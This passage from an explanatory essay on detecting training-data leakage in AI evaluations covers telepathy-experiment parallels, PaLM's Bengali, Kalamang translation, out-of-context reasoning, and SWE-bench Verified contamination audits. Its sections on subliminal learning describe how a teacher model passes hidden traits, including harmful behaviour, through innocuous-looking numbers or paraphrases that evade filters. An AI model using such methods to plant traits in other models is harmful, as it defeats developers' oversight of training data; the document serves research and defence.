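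Hyman and Honorton then set out what they agreed on in *A Joint Communiqué* (1986). They agreed that the results as a whole were better than chance, and that neither selective reporting nor multiple analysis could reasonably explain all of the excess. They still disagreed about whether it was evidence of telepathy, and left the verdict to future experiments under stricter rules. Experimenters were to guard against sensory leakage, test and document their randomisation, correct for the number of analyses they ran, declare beforehand whether a study was a pilot or a real test, and publish the full procedure.

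Honorton had already begun a series in which a computer selected the targets and ran much of the procedure. He and the psychologist Daryl Bem presented it to a wider audience in 1994. In eleven experiments, 240 people took part in 329 sessions and were right 32% of the time. That is about 106 hits, compared with the 82 expected by chance. Chance alone would produce a surplus at least that large in roughly one of every 500 such series.

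Hyman accepted that these experiments met most of the new standards. But he noticed that the hit rate was above chance only for video clips, not for still pictures. He also found that the hit rate rose with the number of times a clip had served as the target.

| Times the clip had been the target | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| once | 25% |
| twice | 28% |
| three times | 38% |
| six or more | 52% |

Videotape wears a little each time it plays. A clip that the sender had watched repeatedly might look different from the three foils, and the receiver could pick it without knowing why. Hyman's finding doesn't prove that this happened, and he spotted the pattern after the results were in, when some pattern is easy to find. But the explanation is specific, and an experimenter could test it by making fresh copies.

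In 1999 Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman pooled 30 later ganzfeld studies and found no significant effect. The combined score was 0.70 standard deviations above chance, and luck alone would produce a score at least that high about a quarter of the time. Bem and two colleagues then added newer studies and sorted them by how closely they followed the standard procedure, and the score rose to 2.59. Critics objected to their selection. A further review in 2010 counted 483 hits in 1,498 sessions, again 32%, and Hyman objected to that too. Each side chose which experiments to include after the results were known, so neither could convince the other.

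### The Transparent Psi Project

Preregistration removes that choice because researchers publish the test, the number of trials and the scoring rule before they collect any data. The Transparent Psi Project, which Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues reported in 2023, combined preregistration with so many other safeguards that hiding a bad result would have been very hard.

The project repeated Bem's 2011 experiment, not the ganzfeld. In Bem's experiment, people saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture's position only after each guess, so nobody could have leaked the answer beforehand. Bem's 100 participants still found erotic pictures in 53.07% of 1,560 trials, when chance would give 50%.

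Kekecs and colleagues had believers and sceptics design the replication together, so that neither side could reject the method after seeing the result. They decided in advance when to stop collecting data. Laboratories in several countries ran the sessions, and the software sent each result straight to a public archive, where anyone could watch the data accumulate. The experimenters kept logs and filmed trial sessions to show that they could follow the procedure. Outside auditors checked the project for misconduct.

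After 37,836 trials, the participants had been right 49.89% of the time, about 40 hits short of half. In a test of that size, luck moves the score by about a quarter of a percentage point, so an effect as large as Bem's would have stood out. The result is a much better reason to disbelieve Bem's finding than another argument over old studies, because the people most inclined to dispute it had approved the test. It doesn't settle what happened in the ganzfeld experiments.

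### Whether the comparison is fair

Someone who defends language models could object that it is a mistake to be as sceptical of them as of telepathy. Nobody has established telepathy, so when a telepath succeeds it is reasonable to assume a leak even before anyone finds one. Models, however, demonstrably generalise. Suppose a result is 20 times as likely if an ability is real as it is if the ability is absent. A person who puts the odds of telepathy at one in a million should move to about one in 50,000 and keep looking for the leak. A person who gives even odds that a model can solve a certain kind of problem should move to 20 to 1 in favour.

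Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, goes further in *The Mimicry Trap* (2026) and argues that disbelief can become impossible to refute. A sceptic who is convinced that a certain kind of being cannot have an ability dismisses any sign of it as imitation or contamination, so no evidence can change the sceptic's mind. One of his examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman who wrote accomplished poetry in Boston. Printers there refused to publish it in 1772 because they didn't believe she could have written it. Eighteen prominent men questioned her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, and sceptics treated her reading and education as reasons to think she had merely absorbed what she wrote.

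Gilestro calls checking for contamination a routine part of evaluating models, and accepts that they memorise particular test questions and rare facts. He objects to critics who say "it was in the training data" about every success, without checking and without saying what would count against the claim. As evidence that models do more than recite, he cites two networks. One was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and researchers found a representation of the board inside it. The other learned a form of arithmetic and contained a small algorithm rather than a table of answers.

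His comparison with schooling is weaker. He points out that we don't ask human mathematicians to prove they never met a similar problem, since that is how they learned. That is fair, but we do mind if a student has seen the exam paper. Evidence that models can generalise also doesn't show that a model did so in a particular case, just as being a good mathematician doesn't rule out having remembered a particular proof from a book.

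Even so, Gilestro reasonably asks sceptics for a criterion that can be tested, that would also count if a human or an animal met it, and that they set before seeing the evidence. For leakage, this means saying how the answers reached the model and predicting where its ability will fail. If the model found the answers on the web, it should do worse offline. If it memorised a published test, it should do worse on new questions of equal difficulty. If a phrase in the prompt gave the answer away, deleting the phrase should lower its score. Hyman's worn-tape explanation meets the requirement because, if it is right, fresh copies should bring the hit rate back to 25%.

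If the model doesn't fail where the sceptic predicted it would, the sceptic should give up the proposed leakage route or at least consider it less important. The sceptic can propose a second route, as long as they make a new prediction from it. After several such predictions have failed, "it must have leaked somehow" is no longer a hypothesis about the model. Someone who claims the model has an ability should likewise say beforehand which new problems it will solve. Otherwise, any success will count in the model's favour and the failures will go unmentioned.

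In one respect, the demand is harder on the sceptic than Gilestro allows. Marks and Kammann were eventually able to obtain the remote-viewing transcripts and find the clues, but an outsider usually can't search a commercial model's training data. Such a critic may have good reason to suspect leakage but be unable to name the document. They can still predict how the model will do on fresh questions, and the developer can search the data.

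## Languages never taught and facts never stated: checking claims against the training data

Researchers who can search a model's training data, or who wrote the data themselves, don't have to guess whether an answer leaked. The best-known case began on 16 April 2023, when the CBS programme *60 Minutes* interviewed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and some of his colleagues. The Daily Beast quotes the correspondent, Scott Pelley, as saying that one Google program adapted on its own to "the language of Bangladesh, which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that after very little prompting in Bengali the program could "translate all of Bengali", according to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023).

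### How much Bengali is 0.026%?

The program was PaLM, a language model that Google had shown to developers the year before. BuzzFeed News reported that Margaret Mitchell, a Hugging Face researcher who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, pointed to Google's paper on it. According to the paper, Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data.

PaLM's training data came to 780 billion tokens, so the 0.026% that was Bengali is about 203 million tokens. The Daily Beast gives a similar figure, 194 million. Even if a Bengali word takes four tokens on average, the data contained about 50 million Bengali words, as many as 500 novels of 100,000 words each. With that much Bengali in the training data, it is wrong to say that PaLM had no exposure to the language.

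The broadcast was therefore wrong. A Google spokesman, Jason Post, replied that the company had never claimed PaLM had no training in Bengali. He said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, and had learned to translate without being trained to. Pichai had made a more specific claim in 2022, telling developers that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Parallel sentences are sentences paired with their translations, and ordinary translation software learns from them. If PaLM's training data contained none, the model must have inferred from separate texts how the two languages correspond, which would be remarkable.

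### Translations that nobody put there on purpose

A month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, reported what was in PaLM's training data. They divided the data into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, each a document or part of one. One program labelled the language of each word and selected the pieces containing both English and one of 44 other languages. A second program turned every sentence in those pieces into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired sentences from the two languages whose numbers were close. This method can find a translation even when several paragraphs separate it from the original.

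About 0.34% of the pieces contained at least one translation, for a total of more than 30 million sentence pairs. Of these, 43,046 were in Bengali and English, so Pichai's statement was wrong too. Some of the Bengali pairs are probably mismatches, because such software makes more mistakes in less common languages, but Pichai would be right only if nearly all of them were. The search also missed any translation shorter than a sentence, such as an entry in a word list.

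Briakou and colleagues checked the quality of the French pairs by training an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of them. It scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection scored 38.1.

They also found that languages with more text in PaLM's training data had more translations there too, with a correlation of 0.94. A developer who collects a lot of web text in a language should therefore expect it to include translations, even without looking for them.

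Their results also suggest a simpler explanation for Manyika's remark about prompting. When they asked PaLM to translate English sentences and ended the prompt with the label "Bengali:", it answered in Bengali only two-thirds of the time. It scored 27.8 on chrF, another 0–100 measure, which counts matching runs of characters. When they wrote the name of the language in Bengali instead, nearly all the answers were in Bengali and the score rose to 43.5. Changing one word in the prompt can't have taught PaLM Bengali, so it must have been able to translate into the language already, and the new label made the request clearer.

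### What happened without the translations

To test whether the translations made a difference, Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, compared with 540 billion in PaLM. They then trained the same models again, replacing the examples that contained translations with other bilingual text. Those examples were only 0.5% of the data. The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

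| Model | Sample translations in the prompt | Score with all the data | Score without the translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | none | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion weights | five | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion weights | none | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion weights | five | 30.4 | 27.4 |

The smaller model lost more than half its score when it had no samples to follow, while the larger one lost less than a tenth. PaLM may hardly have needed the translations if larger models depend on them even less, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and PaLM is almost 70 times as big as the larger of the two. The experiment is even weaker evidence about Bengali, which belongs to a group of less common languages on which the larger model scored only 6.6 with all the data and five samples, so that model had little ability to lose.

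Even after the researchers removed all the text they could identify as non-English, the larger model scored 17.3 on the same four languages without samples. They attributed this partly to text the filters missed and partly to the similarity of languages written in the Latin alphabet. The true effect of the translations may therefore be larger than the table shows.

Pichai was wrong about what PaLM's training data contained. It is still unknown whether PaLM could have learned to translate Bengali without parallel sentences, and only retraining it without them would settle the question.

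### One grammar book

Mitchell said at the time that an AI can't speak a language it has never had access to. But a prompt can provide that access, and then the tester knows exactly what the model was given. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used this principle in a 2023 test, *Machine Translation from One Book*. It uses Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with "virtually no web presence", according to *Cartridges* (2025). The model receives a grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences with translations, and then has to translate new sentences.

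The grammar book is about 100,000 words long, so the model has roughly one novel's worth of text, compared with PaLM's 500. Tanzer and colleagues suggested that models could use such a book to translate. This would help with the thousands of languages that have a grammar and a dictionary but little else in writing.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, asked which part of the book was responsible. They separated its example sentences and word pairs, which make up 18% of the text, from its explanations of the grammar. They then gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on 100 sentences. They scored the translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that also accounts for word order.

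| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only the examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only the explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The first row is the control for leakage. Without the book, Gemini scored lower than word-by-word dictionary substitution, which scores between 18 and 19. Any Kalamang in its training data was therefore of little use, and the improvement of more than 20 points came from the prompt.

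The other rows show that most of the book's benefit came from its example sentences. For translation into English, the examples alone worked as well as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book was 3.6 points better, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues set out the examples neatly with a word-by-word analysis. The book's explanations also contain Kalamang words, and scores rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. The researchers found no significant benefit from the explanations beyond those extra words. A small translation program trained on the example sentences scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, although it did worse into English.

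So Gemini did learn to translate some Kalamang from the book, but there is no evidence that it did so by studying the rules and applying them. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old and fairly small model, and newer models may make better use of the explanations.

Aycock and colleagues also criticised the comparison with a human. Tanzer's team had compared the models with a person who learned from the same material, but this person could also learn from the test sentences during the test. In a later evaluation, Google asked the same person to rate both their own translations and the models', a problem that blind judging would have avoided.

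The book and the test sentences are published, so a future model may train on them. Researchers were still using the test in 2026, and *SIEVE* (2026) omits sample questions to avoid leaking them. Anyone who tests a new model should first repeat the run without the book. If that score is well above 11, the model may have learned some Kalamang in training.

### The city with a number for a name

A model can also learn a fact that none of its training texts contains. Treutlein and colleagues studied this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) because, if developers removed dangerous information from training data, a model might still piece it together from the remaining hints.

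Researchers gave five cities code names. Paris was City 50337, and the others were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 25,225 short documents. Each document gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another place. One gave the distance from Santiago to City 50337 as 11,800 kilometres, which puts the city somewhere on a large circle around Santiago. A distance from a second place narrows this down to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually shows which point is right. The city can therefore be identified only by combining several documents.

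Afterwards the researchers asked the model which city the code stood for, without showing it the documents again or letting it reason in writing. Across ten fine-tuned copies, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had learned. The researchers asked it which of five dishes was common in the coded city, where the four wrong answers came from nearby countries. It gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a random choice.

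The researchers took care to block other routes to the answer. They picked the numbers in the code names at random, so nothing the model had read could connect 50337 with Paris. They left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres, since a place a few kilometres away would have given away the answer. They also changed each distance by a random amount of up to 200 kilometres, so that the model couldn't match it to a figure it had memorised.

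Paris is also a natural guess for any unnamed city. To allow for this, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the model gave each city's name when they asked about the code names in general. A model that knew the five cities but not which code name stood for which would be right 20% of the time.

The multiple-choice questions contained a less obvious cue. When the options were France and the countries nearest to it, even a model without the extra training tended to choose France, because France was in the middle of the group. The researchers therefore used the countries around Belgium as the options, a group that includes France but isn't centred on it.

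The model may have remembered the documents and done the geometry only when asked. To test this, the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, and it did no better than the baseline. They concluded that the fine-tuned model had probably identified the city during training. This is plausible, although the fine-tuned model had trained on far more documents, 5,045 for each city.

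The 56% is a result for favourable cases. The model's system prompt described a company that gives cities code numbers, which indicated that City 50337 was a real place. The researchers also chose famous cities because the method failed with others. For example, when the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even when the documents included distances to nearby places in Turkey.

Other tasks gave similarly mixed results. Some models were trained only on the outcomes of single coin flips and had to learn how biased the coin was. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips, so no single document could have revealed the answer. When asked, all the models preferred 80%, even those trained on the 70% coin. They had still learned about the bias, though they couldn't report it reliably. Those trained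 on the 80% coin preferred 80% more strongly, and from this the researchers could tell which coin 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models had seen.

### How the model learns the city

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city task and some others with Google's Gemma 3, whose weights are public. They fine-tuned the model with adapters. Often an adapter did little more than add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. This pushed the calculations towards a concept the model already had. When the researchers trained a steering vector directly and added it only where the code name appeared, it worked at least as well as the adapter.

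Training keeps whatever changes improve the model's predictions, and treating City 50337 as Paris improves its predictions of all the distances at once. The model still reaches the answer from other information, so this is inference, but it need not involve anything like drawing circles on a map. This may also explain why the model failed with Ankara. Istanbul is only about 350 kilometres away, so it fits the distances fairly well, and the model probably has a much stronger concept of Istanbul than of Ankara.

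The effect depends heavily on the details of training. Wang and colleagues put an adapter in one well-chosen layer of Gemma, and the model learned the city and, in another task, the mathematical functions. It failed almost completely when they put adapters in every layer. Failure with one training method is therefore weak evidence that a model can't make the inference.

Models can also infer things researchers never asked them to learn. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it began to act as if it were living then.

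However, some apparent inferences are really facts the model memorized in earlier training. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on the code numbers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue used in biology. They held back 379 terms, and the model still learned to give the right code for 5.8% of them, or about 22. A term's meaning doesn't determine its code, so the model is unlikely to have inferred these. Tests before fine-tuning had also shown that the model could already produce most of them, if only occasionally and with the randomness of its answers turned up.

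These codes were probably in the model's original training data, and fine-tuning made them easier to retrieve. This closely resembles cryptomnesia. Holding an item back from fine-tuning doesn't make it new to the model. Treutlein and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing their code names.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Anyone with a map could have worked out from the documents that City 50337 was Paris. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

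The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and keep only the answers that consist entirely of such numbers and separators. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on about 10,000 of these answers. When the researchers ask for its favourite animal, the student sometimes replies, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", even though it never saw the instruction about cats.

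The instruction about cats unintentionally makes the teacher slightly more likely to choose some digits than others. A student that starts as a copy of the same model can match those digits by developing a stronger preference for cats. It could also just learn the digits, and it isn't clear why some students do one and some the other. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers skipped the digits where a teacher with the preference and one without it would have chosen differently. Students trained this way did not pick up the preference.

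Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on the size of the adapter, and the best size was different for cats and eagles. When they changed all the model's weights instead of using an adapter, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After it learned from a wolf-loving teacher with one size of adapter, this rose to 50.4% if the system prompt was the same as in training, but only to 12.9% if the researchers left it out.

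This should reassure developers who train all of a model's weights, but it is less reassuring for customers who fine-tune a commercial model, since many fine-tuning services use adapters. Cloud and colleagues found their most consistent effects through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies there.

A negative result with one kind of data may not hold for another. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Meta's Llama 3.1. In the same month, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reported that a version of Llama 3.1 picked up a preference for tigers from a teacher model that paraphrased ordinary text. A single steering vector carried the preference, much as in the city task.

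A teacher that paraphrases text might pass on a preference simply by mentioning or praising its favourite animal. To rule out this simpler explanation in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), researchers removed unfaithful paraphrases, searched the rest for telltale words and had a second judge check them. Training on paraphrases of unrelated text still made the students 19.1 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins. The rise was almost as large, 18.1 points, when the text contradicted the preference, so the wording must have carried the preference rather than the meaning.

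### Whether filtered data are clean

Suppose a developer had tried to stop GPT-3.5 from learning that City 50337 was Paris by searching its training data for documents that said so. The search would have found nothing to delete, and the model would have learned the answer anyway. Deleting the distances would have worked, but the developer would first have had to realise that they were clues. Charles Tart had the same difficulty when he edited the remote-viewing transcripts.

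The number sequences are even harder to filter, because someone who read every line would find nothing wrong. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, so that developers can remove the ones responsible. According to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), this does not work reliably either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. This matters for models such as Claude, whose training data include synthetic text.

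A claim that a fact was removed from the training data therefore means, at best, only that no document states it. If the model then produces the fact, it may have inferred it from the remaining documents, as GPT-3.5 did with Paris. That would be real inference, but it would also mean that the filter had failed to keep the knowledge out of the model.

Subliminal learning is a weaker explanation for a correct answer to a difficult question. The students in these experiments came to prefer something they already knew about, such as an animal. Cloud and colleagues also passed on harmful behaviour, but a general tendency to misbehave is very different from the solution to a particular problem or the text of a proof. The evidence so far also comes mostly from teachers and students that began as the same model, and attempts with different models have had mixed results. A sceptic who proposes this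 explanation should therefore name a closely related teacher that had the answer, and predict that the effect will weaken or vanish when someone trains an unrelated model on the same data.

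## SWE-bench Verified: finding out whether a model has seen the test

Evaluators can rarely search a commercial model's training data the way Google's researchers searched PaLM's, so they usually have to judge from what the model writes whether it has seen a test. OpenAI tried this with SWE-bench Verified, a programming test whose scores AI companies had been quoting in product launches since 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that every leading model it had examined had seen at least some of the test, and it stopped publishing its own scores.

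### Five hundred old bugs

The original SWE-bench dates from 2023. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then check whether the change works. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, and the rest check that nothing else has broken. Researchers call the fix the project adopted the gold patch.

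OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 programmers screened 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks, with three people checking each one. The screening removed 68.3% of them, mostly because the issue description left out something essential or the tests would have rejected valid solutions. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these in August 2024, and by early 2026 the record was 80.9%.

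OpenAI warned from the start that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. Brand and Denain (2025) found in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and that half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Most of the fixes are also small. The screeners rated 39% of the tasks as less than 15 minutes' work, and those fixes change five lines on average. A model can easily memorise five lines, but it can also write the same lines without having seen them, so a match with the gold patch is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems.

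Sometimes the issue contains the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check of SWE-bench in which 32.67% of the successful patches had their solution in the issue's text or comments. Brand and Denain don't consider this a flaw, because people who report bugs often suggest a fix. That is reasonable for measuring how useful a model is at work, but when the issue gives the solution, a correct patch is no evidence that the model worked it out.

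### Tests that demand a secret word

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a two-part audit. In the first part, engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For one bug in the code checker pylint, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a model that fixed the bug with a function of any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't mention. One task describes a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

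The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that o3 found difficult. Still, the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among those OpenAI didn't audit. Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were faulty.

A faulty task can help detect leakage even though it measures ability badly. If the tests require a name that nobody could work out from the issue, a model that supplies the name has either guessed it or got it from somewhere else. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

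In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." It noted that the code it was working on might be older than the parameter, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django 4.1 did add the parameter, and its release notes describe it.

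This is leakage, but it doesn't require GPT-5.2 to have seen SWE-bench or remembered the gold patch. Release notes are ordinary documentation, and a programmer who had used a later version of Django might also have known the name. The model still had to write working code, and it had an advantage only because the task is set before the later version's release.

OpenAI quotes the reasoning for only this one of the 31 tasks. Some of the other successes may have been good guesses, since some names are more predictable than others. A programmer who needs a function to fetch a type annotation might well call it "get_annotation".

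### Fifteen rounds of questions

For the second part, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized information about SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, then had 15 turns to draw out that information. It could change its questions, the system prompt and the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model labelled how much new information about the task the answer contained, from "none" to "strong".

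OpenAI's first example is a Django task about logging in. GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2 to play a memory game. It gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and part of the description ("shouldn't make a database query when username is None"), then prompted it for the full sentence and the code change.

GPT-5.2 completed the sentence correctly and named the right file and function. It also wrote the same two lines as the gold patch, which make the function stop if either the username or the password is missing. But it put them in the wrong place, although OpenAI presents its answer as the exact gold patch. GPT-5.2 put the lines before the function looks for the username under another name, such as an email address, so they would block everyone who logs in by email. In the real patch, they come after that step.

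The hint also revealed much of the answer. It contained nine of the ten words in the sentence, and the missing one was the name of Django's standard login function. Anyone who knew Django could have guessed that name, and stopping when there is no username follows directly from the hint. Only the check for a missing password was new, and it is a natural addition. The answer may well have come from memory, but it is much weaker evidence of memorization than a character's name restored to a passage that doesn't contain it.

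The obvious objection to the method is that GPT-5 knew the answers, so it could feed them to the other model and then mistake its replies for recall. With 500 tasks, three models and 15 turns, GPT-5 also had up to 22,500 answers to choose from. If one answer in a thousand looked like recall by luck, about 22 would.

OpenAI anticipated the first problem. For every "strong" case, it had another judge check that GPT-5 had not given away too much, and people then reviewed the transcripts it published. This check is useful but depends on what the judge counts as too much, and the Django example passed. OpenAI also doesn't say how many cases were strong. Most importantly, it doesn't report what happens when GPT-5 interrogates a model about tasks written after the model's training. Any "strong" cases there would have to come from hints or good guesses, so their number would show how many to expect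 without leakage.

The example from Claude has a different weakness. Claude recited a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, word for word, but the gold patch deletes those lines, so Claude would have seen them in the actual test. The transcript proves that Claude had memorised part of Astropy, but Claude already knew from the question what the fix was meant to stop.

The Gemini example is much harder to explain without leakage. GPT-5 gave Gemini only the ID of a Django task, which consists of the project's name and a number, and asked for the description and patch. Gemini answered that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. It gave the old and new versions of the pattern that checks usernames, the two places where the pattern appears and the correct line numbers. The ID could not have suggested any of these details. This transcript is enough to establish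 that the task had leaked to Gemini, but it doesn't show whether the other 499 tasks had.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, later probed other models in a way that couldn't give away the patch. Human experts divided each issue into pieces and revealed them one at a time, starting with the most general. A detail counted only if it had not yet appeared in the prompt. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, but this includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which it could often do from knowing the project. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models produced part of the actual patch or details of the tests, which are harder to guess.

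### Naming the file without seeing the code

A simpler experiment is to ask the model a question it shouldn't be able to answer. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the project's name and the text of the issue, without any of the code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model, o3, identified the correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

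Some issues mention the file, so the researchers also calculated the score without issues that contained file paths or import statements. On the remaining tasks, o3 still got 70%. It got 50% on more recent issues from the same projects and 47% on issues from other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas.

A programmer who knows a project can often tell from a bug's description where it must be. The comparison with recent issues accounts for this because the issues come from the same projects. Liang and colleagues attribute the 20-point difference to memory of the particular tasks. Another possible reason is that OpenAI's screeners kept only tasks with clear descriptions, which make the file easier to guess. Consistent with this, o3 scored 63% on tasks from the original SWE-bench that are not in the Verified set, though people also quote and discuss those tasks less.

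The researchers also gave models the code just before a change and asked them to continue it, without telling them what the bug was. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of the passages are probably short enough to guess, but the rate rose from 12.1% to 31.6% across successive Claude models, so the problem was getting worse as models improved.

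None of this measures how much a leak helps a model in the full test, where it can read the code anyway. To investigate this, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects. Their software renamed files, functions and variables consistently, so that Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". It also reordered and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points for the three models that took the whole test. A fourth model, tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, lost 14.4 points.

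Rewording the issues made almost no difference, but changing the names accounted for most of the loss in two models and all of it in the third. In one case, a model took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same patch. The models evidently relied on knowing the projects well, which isn't the same as remembering the answers. An experienced Django programmer would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it.

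The disguise might make any task harder. To check, Chen and colleagues used it on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.27% of them both with and without it. This is the right control, but 17.27% is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. The same drop here would have been four or five tasks, which chance could easily have hidden.

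### Searching for the same words

When developers do have the training data, they usually look for a test by searching for sequences of words that appear in both. *MixtureVitae* (2025) put the test questions into lower case, removed common words such as "the", and cut the rest into overlapping sequences of 13 words. It then deleted standard exam instructions and searched the training data for the remaining sequences. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses sequences of 50 characters instead. It calls a question clean if less than 20% of them appear in the data, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious in between.

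Such a search can catch simple mistakes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that 175 of its 450 logic questions shared a 13-word sequence with the model's training data. The questions and the matching text came from the same collection, which the original check had skipped because the team assumed nobody was training on it. Removing those questions changed the model's scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points, depending on the version.

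The main weakness of matching text is that it can miss paraphrases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* surveyed what developers of leading models disclose about their filters. Every method they named looks for matching sequences of words, with lengths ranging from 10 to 20 words. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search that also finds passages with a few words changed, added or left out, and lists 36 leaked questions that an exact search had missed. This search would probably still miss a fully reworded question.

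Later versions of Django normally contain SWE-bench's gold patches, so a thorough filter would have to delete much of Django from the training data. The filter would also have missed the release notes about "edit_only", which share hardly any wording with the task.

### Canary strings

Test makers can add a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, to every file to make the test easier to find in training data. Developers who want to keep the test out of their training data can then delete any document that contains the string. Outsiders can ask a model to complete the string from its first half. If the missing half has 32 random characters, each a digit or one of six letters, the chance of guessing it is less than one in 10^38, so a model that gets it right must have seen the string somewhere.

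OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canary strings, and that anyone who posts a test online protect it with a password. But a canary string works only if developers look for it and it stays with the test, and someone who pastes a question into a forum usually leaves it out. Canary strings don't help with the Django fixes, which programmers published years before SWE-bench existed.

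### Membership tests

A membership test is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, so it needs no access to the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, one of the best-known membership tests. It is based on the idea that a new text nearly always contains a few words to which the model assigns low probability, while a text the model was trained on contains fewer.

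To apply it, a researcher runs the text through the model and records the probability of each token given the ones before it. The researcher then keeps only the least probable tokens, for example the lowest 20%, and averages their surprise:

Min-K% score = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | earlier tokens), over the n least probable tokens

Suppose a text has ten tokens and the two least probable have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02. With natural logarithms, the score is (4.61 + 3.91)/2 = 4.26. If those probabilities were 0.5 and 0.6, the score would be 0.60, and the researcher would suspect the text was in the training data.

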